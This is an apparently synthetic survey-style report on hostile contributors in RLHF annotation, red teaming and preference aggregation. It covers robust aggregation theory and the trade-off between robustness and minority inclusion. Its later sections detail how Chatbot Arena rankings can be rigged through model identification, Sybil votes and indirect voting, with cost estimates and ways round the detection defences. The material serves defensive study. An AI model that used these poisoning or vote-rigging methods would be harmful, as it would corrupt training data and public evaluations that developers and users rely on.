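# Diverse and hostile contributors in AI oversight, red-teaming and preference aggregation

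## The three processes and what counts as a hostile contribution

Companies that build AI systems rely on outside judgement. They pay people to compare a chatbot's answers, invite testers to break a model before its release, and, in a few cases, ask members of the public to help write the principles a model should follow. There is a strong case for asking many people, because a small trusted team has limited experience to draw on. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) argue in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* that input from varied people makes developers less likely to miss something important and the public more likely to accept the outcome. But an open process also lets in people who do not read the question, people who lie to get their way, and people who want the system to do harm. It is difficult to keep the process open while preventing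 such people from exploiting it.

### The three processes

A *preference aggregator* takes in what many people want, expressed as votes, rankings, scores or written wishes, and produces a single result, such as a winner or a score. The procedure for combining them is called the aggregation rule. An election is the familiar example. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (An and Du, 2026) lists machine-learning systems that also aggregate preferences but are not called aggregators, including auction software that learns from bids and ranking models that learn from clicks. The most important for this report is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the main method developers use to turn a raw text-predicting model into a usable assistant.

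RLHF has four steps. The language model writes two or more answers to the same prompt. A person, usually a paid annotator, marks which answer is better by some standard such as helpfulness or harmlessness. The developers use many such comparisons to fit a reward model, a second network that gives any answer a numerical score. Then they use reinforcement learning to train the language model to write answers that score highly. Some newer methods skip the reward model and train the language model directly on the comparisons, though people still make them.

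The usual way of fitting the reward model treats each comparison as a noisy reading of a difference in score. If $r(x,y)$ is the score of answer $y$ to prompt $x$, the chance that an annotator prefers $y_1$ to $y_0$ is

$$P(y_1 \succ y_0) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_0))}}$$

and the developers look for the scores that make the recorded choices most probable. Suppose 73 annotators in 100 prefer $y_1$. The best-fitting gap between the two scores is then about 1. If ten of the 73 change sides, the gap falls to about 0.53. Nothing in either number records who the minority were or why they disagreed. Conitzer and colleagues point out that the method assumes one true reward function behind everybody's choices and puts every departure from it down to noise. With a varied group of annotators, that assumption amounts to an aggregation rule, and an opaque one.

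An *oversight panel* is a group of people, AI models or both that judges how an AI system behaves or what rules it should obey. The panel takes a case or a draft rule, together with its members' opinions of it, and produces a verdict or an amended rule. Citizens' assemblies, whose organisers pick members to mirror a whole population, are one template. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) describes a method called Collective Constitutional AI, in which a representative outside group chooses the written principles and a language model then applies them to individual answers.

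A *red team* is a group of people whom a developer asks to make an AI system fail so that its faults can be fixed. A red-team pool collects attempts at misuse and produces reports of what went wrong. Baum (2024), in *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics*, describes red teaming in general as studying how a scheme can go wrong or be abused, in order to fix it or choose another, and compares it to "white hat" hacking in computer security.

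In red teaming, adversarial behaviour is hostile when it is aimed at the testing programme rather than the model. A tester who spends a week coaxing insults out of a chatbot is doing the job. The same tester becomes hostile by inventing failures, submitting one finding under four names to collect four payments, or withholding the worst discovery for private use. A red team can also legitimately look for weaknesses in a process. Baum, for example, lists ways of rigging collective decisions about AI so that designers can guard against them.

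### Five kinds of troublesome contributor

*Careless* contributors click without thinking. When Anthropic hired crowdworkers for an early RLHF project in 2022, it did not screen them for agreement with one another or with its own staff, but Coyne recounts that it banned a small number whose data were very poor. Some apparent carelessness comes from unclear instructions. In the same year, OpenAI told annotators to ensure outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", which left them to guess whether to apply company policy, common opinion or their own conscience. Coyne suspects that this kind of confusion explains part of the low agreement between annotators across the field.

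*Sincere dissenters* read the question, answer honestly and want something that many others do not. In *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026) analysed written survey answers from 1,500 English-speaking crowdworkers in 75 countries about how an AI model should behave. Some wanted guardrails and others rejected them. Truthfulness, at 49%, was the only value that more than a quarter of respondents asked for, and they meant different things by it: some wanted sources, some expert opinion and some unpopular views. These shares are approximate, because two people who coded the same sample of answers agreed only moderately (a kappa of 0.49, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Respondents were split over guardrails whatever the exact shares.

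*Strategic* contributors have a preference and misstate it. Conitzer and colleagues give an example with ratings from 0 to 10. An evaluator thinks an answer deserves a 3 and expects two others to give it a 6. An honest 3 would produce an average of 5, while a dishonest 0 lowers the average to 4, which is closer to what the evaluator wanted. Every reasonable voting rule sometimes rewards this behaviour, so a developer who called all of it an attack would count many ordinary voters as attackers.

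*Malicious* contributors want the result to be bad for other people. For example, an annotator might know that a chatbot has named a dangerous dose of a medicine but mark the answer as correct, hoping that the model will repeat it. The strategist in the previous example would have been content if everyone else had happened to agree, but agreement would not satisfy this annotator, whose aim is to harm people.

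*Coordinated or duplicated* contributors carry more weight than their number warrants. In a Sybil attack, for example, one person may take part under forty identities. Conitzer and colleagues describe a defence called false-name-proofness, which means that nobody can gain by participating through several accounts. This property matters a great deal in an online vote but not at all in a faculty meeting where colleagues raise their hands. Baum adds that if AI systems ever obtained a vote, an owner could multiply votes by copying the program onto more machines. Coordination alone is not hostile, because a patients' group that urges its members to answer a public consultation brings in real people, each of whom counts once.

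A contributor is hostile when the purpose of their input is to damage or capture the result. This includes the false report about the medicine and forty accounts controlled by one person, but not carelessness or dissent. Strategic reporting is hostile if the person wants control, but not if they want a better compromise. Ratings don't reveal purpose, so defences against attackers can also catch dissenters. An awkward consequence of this definition is that someone who despises an ethnic group and truthfully reports a preference for answers that demean it counts as a sincere dissenter.

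### What annotators are for

Whether such a rating is a defect depends on what the developer wanted from the annotator. Coyne finds three conceptions of the annotator's role in the RLHF literature, and engineers seldom state them and often mix them.

On the *extension* model, annotators stand in for designers who lack the time to judge every case. The right answer is whatever the designers would have said. It therefore makes sense to recruit people who tend to agree with the designers, check their work against the designers' own answers, and overrule them freely. Coyne's clearest example is OpenAI's 2022 InstructGPT project, whose researchers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences. They applied a "soft" rejection to candidate annotators who agreed with them less than 75% of the time.

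On the *evidence* model, annotators know something that the designers do not. If it is a fact, such as whether a dose is right, the developer should look for expertise and can take agreement between annotators as a good sign. If it is a community's attitude, such as whether people would find a phrase offensive, the developer needs a representative sample, and disagreement is part of the finding. Reducing the answers to a single yes or no would discard what the developer set out to measure, so Coyne recommends passing on the percentage.

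In the *authority* model, annotators give the developer a reason to act because of who they are, whether or not they are right. Coyne does not think a lone crowdworker has this authority, but a random or representative group might if the developer has agreed to heed it. He calls such a group a "mini-legislature". It can settle questions on which reasonable people continue to disagree, such as whether a model should take sides in a political controversy. Testing its members for agreement with the designers would defeat the group's purpose.

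Coyne's cases concern tone, song lyrics, a disputed election and medication, but his models can also be applied to an annotator who prefers a demeaning answer. Designers who follow the extension model and do not share the hatred in that answer treat the rating as an error, without needing to ask whether the annotator was hateful or tired. This approach is simple, but it offers no protection against the designers themselves, because the rating would count as correct under the model if they shared the hatred.

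Under the evidence model, the rating's value depends on the question. If the question was whether the answer harms anyone, the rating is weak evidence, and the people the answer demeans are likely to be better witnesses. (Coyne draws on standpoint epistemology, the view that people in a given social position often know things about its harms that outsiders cannot anticipate.) If the question was what the community thinks, the rating is good data, because a survey that drops its racist respondents understates racism. The developer still has to decide what to do with an accurate figure.

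On the authority model the vote counts, and a developer who removes it because of its content undermines the reason the group's verdict is binding. Coyne says the group's discretion need not be boundless, and its judgement about what is "harmful" must still be a reasonable view of harmfulness. Someone has to apply that limit, and the group itself can hardly do so.

What counts as an attack also depends on which of the three models a developer adopts. A developer who wants contributors to reproduce his own judgement has reason to remove anyone who diverges from it, whatever their motive. One who wants evidence should worry most about dishonesty, and strategic ratings spoil the evidence just as malicious ones do. For a mini-legislature, the most serious threat is impersonation, because a body in which one person holds several seats can't claim to represent anybody. Strategic voting, however,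 is a normal part of how legislatures work. I think much of the disagreement about how strictly to police contributors is about which of these roles they have.

### Whether malevolent preferences should count

The hateful rating raises an older question in moral philosophy, whether malevolent preferences should count. The economist John Harsanyi argued in *Morality and the theory of rational behaviour* that they should have no weight, even though he defined the good of society by people's own preferences and held that the final test of what is good for someone is what that person wants. Because people act on false beliefs, poor reasoning and strong emotion, he counted only their "true" preferences, the ones they would have if they knew all the relevant facts, reasoned with the greatest care and were in a state of mind fit for rational choice. A calm and well-informed sadist passes that test,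 so Harsanyi also excluded "clearly antisocial" preferences such as sadism, envy, resentment and malice.

Harsanyi argued that if our duties to other people rest on general goodwill, then goodwill towards one person cannot oblige anyone to help him hurt another out of spite. In his view, the spiteful person remains a member of the moral community, though "not with his whole personality", and his other wishes still deserve consideration. On this principle, a developer running an annotation project would discard an annotator's hateful ratings but keep that person's views on accuracy, tone and length.

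Excluding hostile preferences matters most when the haters are many and the targets few, because that is when the targets most need protection. One can argue against the exclusion because, if every preference counts, the targets' wish to be left alone will usually outweigh the pleasure of those who would hurt them, but it will not when the targets are so outnumbered.

Applying the exclusion is a harder problem. Harsanyi sorted preferences by motive, but RLHF collects choices. As Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale observe, a comparison of two answers does not show why the annotator preferred one, or whether the reasons were good. Resentment is especially hard to judge, because people who have suffered a wrong do resent it, and an outsider can easily mistake their complaint for ill will. Harsanyi knew that he lacked a test. He cited the German philosopher Leonard Nelson, who had divided interests into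 legitimate and illegitimate, but conceded that Nelson gave no clear criterion for the division and left the problem for another occasion.

Without a criterion for whose wishes count, somebody has to use their own discretion, which gives them power over the result. Conitzer and colleagues raise this worry about a milder practice, correcting ratings for known quirks of human psychology, and ask whether people could abuse it to remove inconvenient feedback. Baum develops the worry in full, defining manipulation as any action that alters society's aggregate values so that the outcome suits the person who took it. He says it can occur in three places: standing (who counts), measurement (how to find out what those people value) and aggregation (how to combine their values into one decision).

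Baum regards several rules for standing as ethically defensible. One admits only people who meet certain moral standards and excludes "social deviants", while another admits every moral subject now alive. Because more than one rule is defensible, designers can work out which will produce the result they want, adopt it, and justify the choice on ethical grounds. Harsanyi's exclusion can be abused in the same way.

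Loaded questions and short lists of options can bias measurement. The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, which Baum directs, published a summary of the paper under the same title. It includes a picture of a real example, the ballot from the 1938 referendum on Germany's annexation of Austria, which had a larger circle for "yes" than for "no".

A designer can manipulate the result through the aggregation rule alone, without excluding voters or slanting questions. Conitzer and colleagues give an example in which 23 voters rank three options, A, B and C. Under the Borda count, which awards two points for a first place and one for a second, C wins. Under instant runoff, which eliminates the option with the fewest first places and transfers its votes, A wins. Under ranked pairs, which works from head-to-head majorities, B wins. The ballots are the same in all three counts, so a designer who has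 seen a sample of them can choose the winner by choosing the rule. An and Du report that common RLHF objectives amount to a Borda count even when their designers meant to take no position on how to aggregate preferences.

Outsiders can break into the system and change the tally, persuade or trick its designers into changing it, or feed it adversarial input, which is data altered so that a learning system misreads it. Baum gives the extreme case of a system that aggregates the values of everyone now alive. A massacre would change the result just as a shift in opinion would, so if the system were powerful enough, a state might see a reason to commit one.

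Designers are still entitled to make the initial decisions about standing, measurement and aggregation. They cannot hand these decisions to society, because society has no collective verdict until someone has made them. Designers may also benefit from appearing to defer to society. Baum compares a rigged aggregation to the sham elections that authoritarian rulers use to look legitimate. Coyne describes a similar corporate practice, in which a developer advertises its annotators' independent judgement while selecting them for agreement with its staff, so that responsibility for harm seems to pass to people who never had control.

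Baum's evidence comes from gerrymandering and voter suppression, and he wrote in 2024 that AI systems built on social choice were uncommon and mostly used for research. If RLHF is already a form of social choice, as An and Du maintain, he understates how current the issue is. His definition is also very broad. It covers the campaign for women's suffrage and the teaching of ethics, both of which he approves of. It would also cover InstructGPT's 75% threshold, which OpenAI's researchers disclosed along with whose preferences they were serving. A developer who used the same threshold but claimed to speak for the public would be doing something worse, though the data might look identical.

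Baum concludes that to tell good manipulation from bad, designers need an ethical standard that does not come from the aggregate. One of his suggestions is a hybrid in which an independent aim, such as total welfare, sets the bounds and people's votes decide the rest. For systems that serve a single user, *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) instead proposes aligning the assistant with the norms of its role, meaning what a good assistant would do, because a person's preferences may be normatively unacceptable. A demeaning answer then fails because good assistants do not demean people, and nobody has to assess the annotator who liked it.

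Under either proposal, someone must still decide which contributions count as hostile, whether by choosing the independent aim or by writing down the norms of the role. Developers have less room to steer the result if they publish a rule before collecting ratings, and use it to exclude kinds of answers rather than kinds of people, than if they adjust a filter after seeing the votes.

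## Why protection against attackers can silence minorities

A developer who does not want to judge contributors' motives can use robust aggregation, which limits how far any small group can move the result, whatever its members submit. This works well when honest people roughly agree, but when they disagree, the rule cannot distinguish an honest minority from an equally large group of attackers, so it suppresses both.

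### Means, medians and the breakdown point

Suppose a developer asks 100 people how many hours a day a child should spend with a chatbot. Ninety-nine answer 2 and one types 10,000. The mean rises to about 102 hours, and that one person could have produced any other figure by typing a different number. The median, the middle answer when all the answers are sorted, stays at 2. Limiting the scale also helps. If the form rejects numbers above 24, one person can raise the mean to at most 2.22.

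Most of the theory comes from distributed machine learning, in which many computers train one model together. Each computer uses its own data to calculate how the model's parameters should change, then sends the result to a server as a list of numbers called a gradient. The server combines the gradients and updates the model. Engineers call a computer "Byzantine" if it sends arbitrary gradients, whether because of a bug, corrupted data or malice. The term comes from a 1982 paper by Leslie Lamport, Robert Shostak and Marshall Pease about generals who cannot trust one another's messages. A system that averages the gradients cannot tolerate even one Byzantine computer, as El-Mhamdi, Farhadkhani and colleagues (2020) note in *Collaborative Learning in the Jungle (Decentralized, Byzantine, Heterogeneous, Asynchronous and Nonconvex Learning)*. Much of this arithmetic also applies to ratings. *Adaptive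 and Robust Cost-Aware Proof of Quality for Decentralized LLM Inference Networks* (2026), for example, uses it on scores from possibly malicious evaluators in networks of language models.

Several rules resist attackers better than the mean does. A trimmed mean drops a fixed number of the highest and lowest values and averages the rest. When the inputs are lists, it does this separately for each position, so a contributor with one extreme answer keeps their influence over the other questions. The geometric median treats each list as a point and returns the point with the smallest total distance to all of them. For single numbers, it is the same as the ordinary median. Krum is harsher because it picks one contributor's input and discards the others. *Byzantine Accountability Without Consensus* (2026) defines Krum for $n$ inputs of which at most $f$ are hostile. The rule scores each input by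 the sum of squared distances to its $n-f-2$ nearest neighbours and returns the input with the lowest score.

If $f$ of $n$ inputs come from hostile contributors, the hostile share is $\delta = f/n$. A rule's breakdown point is the hostile share at which its guarantee fails. *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization* (Karimireddy, He and Jaggi, 2020) requires the expected squared error to be at most $c\,\delta\rho^2$ below this point, where $\rho$ reflects how far apart the honest inputs are and $c$ is a constant that depends on the rule. With no attackers, such a rule recovers the honest average exactly. The mean has a breakdown point of zero when the inputs have no limits. A trimmed mean that drops the 20 highest and 20 lowest values withstands 20 attackers, but if 21 people submit enormous numbers, one stays in the average.

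No rule is guaranteed to work when half of the inputs are hostile. If 50 people submit 0 and 50 submit 1,000, either half could be the honest one, and the attackers can make the gap as wide as they like. Methods therefore usually require fewer than half of the inputs to be hostile. In *Distributed Statistical Machine Learning in Adversarial Settings* (2017), Chen, Su and Xu come close to that limit with a training method based on the geometric median. In *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing* (2020), Karimireddy, He and Jaggi prove that Krum withstands just under a quarter of the inputs being hostile if the server first averages the inputs in small random groups. El-Mhamdi and colleagues show that attackers must make up less than a third when there is no trusted server and messages can arrive late.

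These limits apply to the inputs a rule combines, which may be a small sample of the pool. Suppose a fifth of a large annotator pool is hostile, and the developer sends each answer to five annotators at random. Hostile annotators will form a majority on about 6% of answers, and the chance of at least one hostile majority in fifty answers is about 95%. Otsuka, Takezawa and Yamada describe the same problem in *Delayed Momentum Aggregation* (2025), where a server receives inputs from only some of the computers in each round. If most of those computers are hostile, no rule that uses only that round's inputs can reliably distinguish hostile inputs from honest ones.

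### Two explanations for the same ratings

An aggregation rule can go wrong even when attackers are well short of half the contributors. Suppose 100 people rate a chatbot's answer, giving 1 if they find it offensive and 0 if not. Eighty submit 0 and 20 submit 1. If the 20 are honest members of a community that the answer mocks, the right average is 0.2. If they are attackers who want the developer to withdraw a harmless answer, the right average is 0, because all the honest ratings are 0.

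The ratings are identical in the two cases, so a rule that uses only the ratings must return the same number in both. The right answers are 0.2 apart, so that number must be off by at least 0.1 in at least one case.

| Rule | Result | Error if the 20 are honest | Error if the 20 are attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Median | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Trimmed mean, 10 off each end | 0.125 | 0.075 | 0.125 |
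| Trimmed mean, 20 off each end | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Halfway between the two answers | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The geometric median and Krum also return 0. The mean is correct if everyone is honest, and the median is correct if the 20 are attackers. To minimize expected squared error, a designer who thinks the 20 are honest with probability $p$ would return $0.2p$, but the designer cannot learn $p$ from the ratings.

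A minority does not always lose all its influence. Suppose the other 80 people give marks from 2 to 6 on a ten-point scale, while the 20 all give 10. The median of the whole group is then around the fiftieth-lowest mark instead of the fortieth, so the minority has pulled it up somewhat. But the result would be the same if the 20 had given 7, because the median depends on which side of it their marks fall, not on how strongly they object.

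### How diversity weakens the protection

Allouah, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *Fixing by Mixing*, give a definition of robust aggregation that covers most of the rules above. A rule $F$ is robust to $f$ attackers, with coefficient $\kappa$, if for any inputs $x_1,\dots,x_n$ and every group $S$ of $n-f$ of them

$$\|F(x_1,\dots,x_n)-\bar{x}_S\|^2 \;\le\; \kappa\cdot\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{i\in S}\|x_i-\bar{x}_S\|^2 .$$

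Here $\bar{x}_S$ is the average of the group. The left side is the squared error if $S$ is the honest group, and the right side is $\kappa$ times the variance within that group. The inequality has to hold for every such group because nobody knows which one is honest.

In the example, protecting against 20 attackers means allowing for the possibility that the 80 people who submitted 0 are the honest group. Their ratings have no variance, so the right side is zero and the rule must return exactly 0. But the honest group could also be the 20 people who submitted 1 and 60 of those who submitted 0, with attackers submitting the other 20 zeros. That group's average is 0.25 and its variance is 0.1875. Returning 0 then gives a squared error of 0.0625, a third of the variance, so $\kappa$ must be at least 1/3.

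The general lower limit is

$$\kappa \ge \frac{f}{n-2f},$$

which comes to 1/8 when the rule allows for 10% hostile inputs, 1/3 at 20% and 2 at 40%. The guaranteed error therefore grows both with the hostile share and with the disagreement among honest people. If the honest inputs are all alike, the error is zero, and attackers gain nothing by submitting something else. If honest people differ widely, attackers can pass for honest people with unusual views.

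By the same reasoning, a robust rule must give a group no influence if everyone outside it gives the same answer and the group is no larger than the number of attackers the designer has allowed for. El-Mhamdi and colleagues prove a version of this for their setting, which they call the quasi-unanimity lemma. A median allows for attackers up to just under half of the contributors, so it can leave an honest group of 49 in 100 with no influence.

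Better rules of this type do not change the conclusion. In *Fixing by Mixing*, Allouah and colleagues derive coefficients for the median, the geometric median and Krum that do not shrink to zero as the number of attackers does, because these rules can differ from the honest average even when nobody is attacking. They propose nearest neighbour mixing, which replaces each input with the average of the $n-f$ inputs closest to it before the server applies another rule. This brings the coefficient to within a constant factor of the lower limit. In the example, each 0 stays at 0 because its 80 nearest inputs are all zeros. Each 1 becomes 0.25, the average of 20 ones and 60 zeros, so the median is still 0.

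In repeated training, diversity can also lower the breakdown point itself. Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Distributed Learning*, describe the differences between honest computers with two numbers, $G$ and $B$. $G$ limits the disagreement that remains when the average gradient is zero, and $B$ determines how much more the computers may disagree as the average gradient grows. The breakdown point is then

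$$\frac{1}{2+B^2}.$$

It is a half when $B=0$, a third when $B=1$ and a quarter when $B^2=2$.

Their proof has the same structure as the two-case example. One group of $f$ computers pulls the model towards a distant point, another group of $f$ pulls it towards zero, and the rest pull weakly towards zero. The server receives the same messages whichever of the two groups is hostile. Once the hostile share reaches the breakdown point, the distant point can be arbitrarily far away without violating the limits that $G$ and $B$ set on honest disagreement, so the possible error is unlimited.

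The same researchers illustrated the effect by training a simple classifier of handwritten digits on ten honest computers and between one and nine hostile ones, giving each computer images of only one digit. They tried the trimmed mean, Krum, the median and the geometric median, each with nearest neighbour mixing. All four failed once more than a quarter of the computers were hostile. That figure applies more closely to systems that learn step by step from many people's separate data. It does not carry over directly to a single round of ratings, which has no counterpart to $B$ and for which the limit remains a half.

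More data of the same kind will not solve the problem either. *Optimal Complexity in Byzantine-Robust Distributed Stochastic Optimization with Data Heterogeneity* (Shi, Peng and colleagues, 2025) splits the error into a part that shrinks as the computers process more samples and a part that remains however long they train. The lower limit of the remaining part rises with the assumed share of hostile computers and with the diversity of the honest data.

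### The cost of expecting too many attackers

A trimmed mean or Krum needs an estimate of how many inputs are hostile, and a developer rarely knows the true number. Chen, Zhang and Huang (2025), in *Trade-off in Estimating the Number of Byzantine Clients in Federated Learning*, work out what happens when the estimate is wrong. Federated learning is a form of distributed learning in which participants, called clients, keep their data private and send only model updates. If the server allows for $\hat{f}$ attackers and there are really $f$, an estimate that is too low can produce an error of any size. If the estimate is right or too high, the coefficient must be at least

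$$\frac{\hat{f}}{n-f-\hat{f}},$$

and they show that one rule comes within a constant factor of this limit.

Suppose the 100 ratings all come from honest people, but the designer has allowed for 20 attackers. The formula gives a coefficient of 20/80, or 1/4. The variance of the ratings is 0.16, so the squared error can be as large as 0.04, which is an error of 0.2. The rule makes exactly this error when it returns 0 instead of 0.2. The designer has then removed the minority's influence to guard against attackers who weren't present. Allowing for 40 attackers would have raised the coefficient to at least 2/3.

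Chen and colleagues tested the trade-off by training an image classifier on photographs divided among 16 clients, with a server that used a trimmed mean. To allow for seven attackers, the server dropped 14 of the 16 values at each position in the list. With no attackers and very different mixtures of photographs across clients, this precaution lowered accuracy from 65.6% without trimming to 43.4%. When the clients held similar mixtures, it lowered accuracy only from 80.2% to 77.9%.

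In other runs, four of the 16 clients were hostile and sent random noise. When the server allowed for only three attackers, accuracy was between 11% and 26%, depending on how similar the honest clients were. Random guessing would have scored 10%. When the server allowed for four, accuracy was between 55% and 76%. A developer who is unsure how many attackers there are therefore has good reason to guess high, but doing so lowers accuracy most when the contributors are diverse. The experiment measured only overall accuracy, so it does not show which clients lost most. But a trimmed mean removes the highest and lowest values, and clients with unusual data are likely to supply many of them.

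In the limitations of *Collaborative Learning in the Jungle*, El-Mhamdi and colleagues acknowledge that their algorithms, like all Byzantine learning algorithms, essentially filter out outliers, which in practice "may discard minorities with vastly diverging views". They call the trade-off between inclusivity and robustness fundamental and leave it to future research. Their remark is a warning about the method, since their experiments measured speed and convergence and did not test what happens to minorities. The two-case example supports calling the trade-off fundamental, at least for rules that can use only the submitted values.

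*martFL* (2023) measures a version of this trade-off in a marketplace where data providers submit model updates. It defines inclusiveness as the percentage of honest providers whose updates the system uses, and robustness as the percentage of malicious providers it excludes. In the paper's tests, Krum tended to be highly robust but less inclusive, while the paper's own system had the best balance in every case. The excluded providers were not necessarily members of a social minority, but a developer running a feedback programme could report both percentages for each population group.

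The plain mean can also be worth keeping. In *Mean Aggregator is More Robust than Robust Aggregators under Label Poisoning Attacks*, Peng, Li and colleagues (2024) study attackers who can put false labels on their data but otherwise follow the rules, which limits the harm they can do. They prove that when honest participants' data differ enough, the mean's error is within a constant factor of the smallest achievable without knowing who is honest. The error bound for the trimmed mean is larger by a factor of $1/(1-2\delta)^2$, where $\delta$ is the hostile share of participants. This factor is about 1.6 when a tenth of the participants are hostile and 25 when two fifths are.

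The experiments used nine honest participants and one who mislabelled images. When the researchers divided the images at random, the mean was clearly less accurate than the robust rules on the simplest task. When each participant held images of only one class, every rule lost accuracy, but the mean lost the least.

Like a false label, a false rating on a scale from 0 to 1 has a limited effect. Twenty attackers among 100 raters can move the mean by at most 0.2, so a developer with a fixed scale and a varied public needs a robust rule much less than an engineer who combines numbers of any size. But if the developer withdraws any answer with a mean above 0.15, 20 attackers can remove a harmless answer by rating it 1.

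### Information that can break the tie

To do better than this, a developer needs information about the 20 people besides their ratings, such as verified identities. The theorems above are stated in terms of the number of participants, and El-Mhamdi and colleagues assume that honest computers can check who sent each message, which rules out Sybil attacks. If one person had submitted all 20 ratings of 1 and the developer counted that person once, the mean would fall from 0.2 to about 0.012. But people who are entitled to take part may stay away if they lack documents or have reason to fear exposure, and they may belong to the minority whose view the developer needs. Identity checks also wouldn't detect 20 real people who had agreed to lie.

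A contributor's record can help with those 20. *Trustworthy Distributed AI Systems* (2024) distinguishes defences that remove suspicious inputs from those that select participants by their past participation. Selecting by record assumes that people who were honest before will be honest now, but a patient attacker can behave well until an important question comes up. Newcomers have no record. If past honesty is measured by agreement with the majority, a sincere dissenter will build up a bad record by continuing to disagree.

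Trusted reference data avoid that circularity. The developer includes some items whose right answers are already known and gives less weight to people who get them wrong. This assumes that somebody reliable has chosen the answers and that the items cover what contributors know. In one of the *martFL* tests, the reference set contained only a third of the classes, so a contributor who knew the other two thirds would have had little chance to show it. Chen and colleagues add that a server cannot always hold representative samples, because such samples may resemble participants' private data. On questions of values, such as whether a joke is offensive, a reference answer may only record the opinion of whoever wrote it.

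The developer can also look at who agrees with the 20. If their rating has support among people who usually disagree with each other, it is less likely to come from a single organised faction. This check assumes that the developer has identified real divisions and that attackers cannot plant members on each side. It also does little for a small community when only its members see why an answer is offensive, because they may rate honestly and still get no support from others.

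## Establishing who is a real contributor and how much each may weigh

A rule that withstands 20 hostile raters in 100 gives no protection against one person who controls 60 of the accounts. Such Sybil attacks are easiest where people can vote without proving who they are, as they long could on Chatbot Arena, a public website that ranks AI models.

### Votes that rank chatbots

A visitor to Chatbot Arena types a question, and two randomly chosen, unnamed models answer it. The site reveals the models' names only after the visitor votes for the better answer. It turns millions of these votes into a ranking with the formula that developers use to fit a reward model, but it scores whole models instead of single answers. A high rank is valuable publicity, so a developer has a motive to cheat. In January 2025, two groups of researchers used the site's past votes to simulate how much cheating it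 would take to change the ranking.

The site protects itself mainly by hiding which model wrote each answer, so that a cheat cannot tell which answer to favour. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) tests this protection against an attacker who can only use the public site and query the same models elsewhere. With a simple statistical classifier, such an attacker could recognise most of the models tested with more than 95% accuracy.

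The researchers then added an attacker's votes to a record of about 1.7 million real ones and recalculated the ranking as they went. Moving the second-placed model into first place took 696 votes, about 3.5% of the votes that model had already received and 0.04% of all votes on record. Moving the fifth-placed model to the top took 3,127 votes. Models near the bottom had fewer votes and were easier to move, and 381 votes raised the 129th-placed model by four places.

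These figures count only the votes cast after the attacker recognised the target. The site picks models almost at random, so the attacker had to ask about 45,000 questions to cast those 696 votes. The site's operators can monitor and limit questions as well as votes, so they have a chance to notice the attack.

An attacker can avoid most of that waiting. As Min, Pang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, the site calculates all the scores together, so a vote between two models also affects the position of a third. If the rival just above the target loses to another model, the rival's score falls and the target may overtake it without being in that comparison. An attacker who can recognise every model can therefore use every vote to help the target.

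Min and colleagues report that a few hundred rigged votes can be enough to improve a model's ranking. They count every contest the attacker enters, so their figure should be compared with the 45,000 questions in the other study, not its 696 votes. Most of their experiments added 20,000 votes, a little over 1% of the record. When the simulated attacker knew all the models' names, voting only in the target's contests raised it by about four places, and voting in every contest raised it by about ten. The target still gained five or six places when it appeared in none of the new contests. Adding 100,000 honest votes at the same time reduced the gains by about one place at most.

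A more realistic test used 25 models and about 23,000 votes, and the attacker had to guess the models' names. The average gain was about five places for an attacker with the site's past votes and three for one with only the published scores.

Both groups worked offline and did not alter the live ranking. Chatbot Arena told the first group that it knew of no attempt to manipulate the leaderboard. This is weak reassurance, because the more careful attacks in the simulations were hard to detect.

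### Raising the cost of a vote

The researchers warned the site in August and September 2024. The site already blocked bots, limited how fast people could vote, looked for malicious users and threw out votes where an answer revealed the model's name. In January 2025 it was adding logins and reCAPTCHA, Google's test for telling people from bots.

*Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation* estimates the price of an attack as

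$$\lceil N/m\rceil\, c_{\text{account}} + N\,c_{\text{action}} + c_{\text{detector}},$$

where $N$ is the number of questions or votes the attacker needs, $m$ is the number the site allows each account, and the three costs are those of an account, of a single action and of the classifier that recognises the target. If the site had no defences, one account would be enough, actions would be almost free, and the attack would cost about \$440. If it allowed 100 questions per account, 45,000 questions would take 450 accounts.

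The site could also ignore questions that somebody has asked before. The attacker would then have to train a new classifier for each question, which would cost about \$2.20 per question, or roughly \$99,000 for 45,000 questions. But this would do little to stop a developer promoting his own model, since he could hide a watermark in its answers or search for them in his own logs.

Detecting suspicious voters works less well. The researchers compared each user's votes with the usual pattern and flagged anyone whose record would be very unlikely for an ordinary visitor. This caught attackers who voted at random whenever the target was absent, but missed those who followed the public ranking instead. The site could publish slightly altered scores so that anyone copying them would stand out. Larger alterations would catch more attackers but make the ranking less accurate for everybody else. In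 tests by Min and colleagues, an attacker who cast about a fifth of their votes normally was detected only 20% of the time and lost less than 15% of the gain.

They also tried discarding votes for models that were strongly expected to lose. Even when the filter removed every vote for a model whose opponent had more than a 70% chance of winning, the attacks that used every vote still raised the target by six or seven places, compared with nine or ten under a much weaker filter. Like a trimmed mean, the filter also discards honest minority opinions. If 28% of honest visitors prefer the weaker of two models, it removes their votes.

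A rich attacker can get round all these defences by hiring people to vote. The researchers accept this and judge a defence by how much more expensive it makes an attack. Requiring logins makes an attack more expensive because accounts take effort to obtain, but it may also change what honest visitors ask once they no longer feel anonymous.

### Limiting each person to one identity

Behavioural tests for telling people from AI are becoming less useful as AI improves. *Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) notes that AI systems can already write about invented experiences, use websites much as people do and solve some of the puzzles meant to keep them out. One person could therefore have AI agents complete paid surveys or annotation tasks under several names and collect each payment. It is also easy to flood a red-team programme with machine-written reports.

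The alternative is to ask contributors for something that is hard to obtain in bulk. The table draws on Adler and colleagues and on Ford's *Identity and Personhood in Digital Democracy* (2020), which compares several methods.

| Check | What it shows | Who may be left out | What it reveals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phone number or payment | Somebody controls a number or can pay | People with little money or no bank card | A number or payment that others can trace |
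| Official document | An authority has recognised this person | Refugees, stateless people and others without papers | Legal identity |
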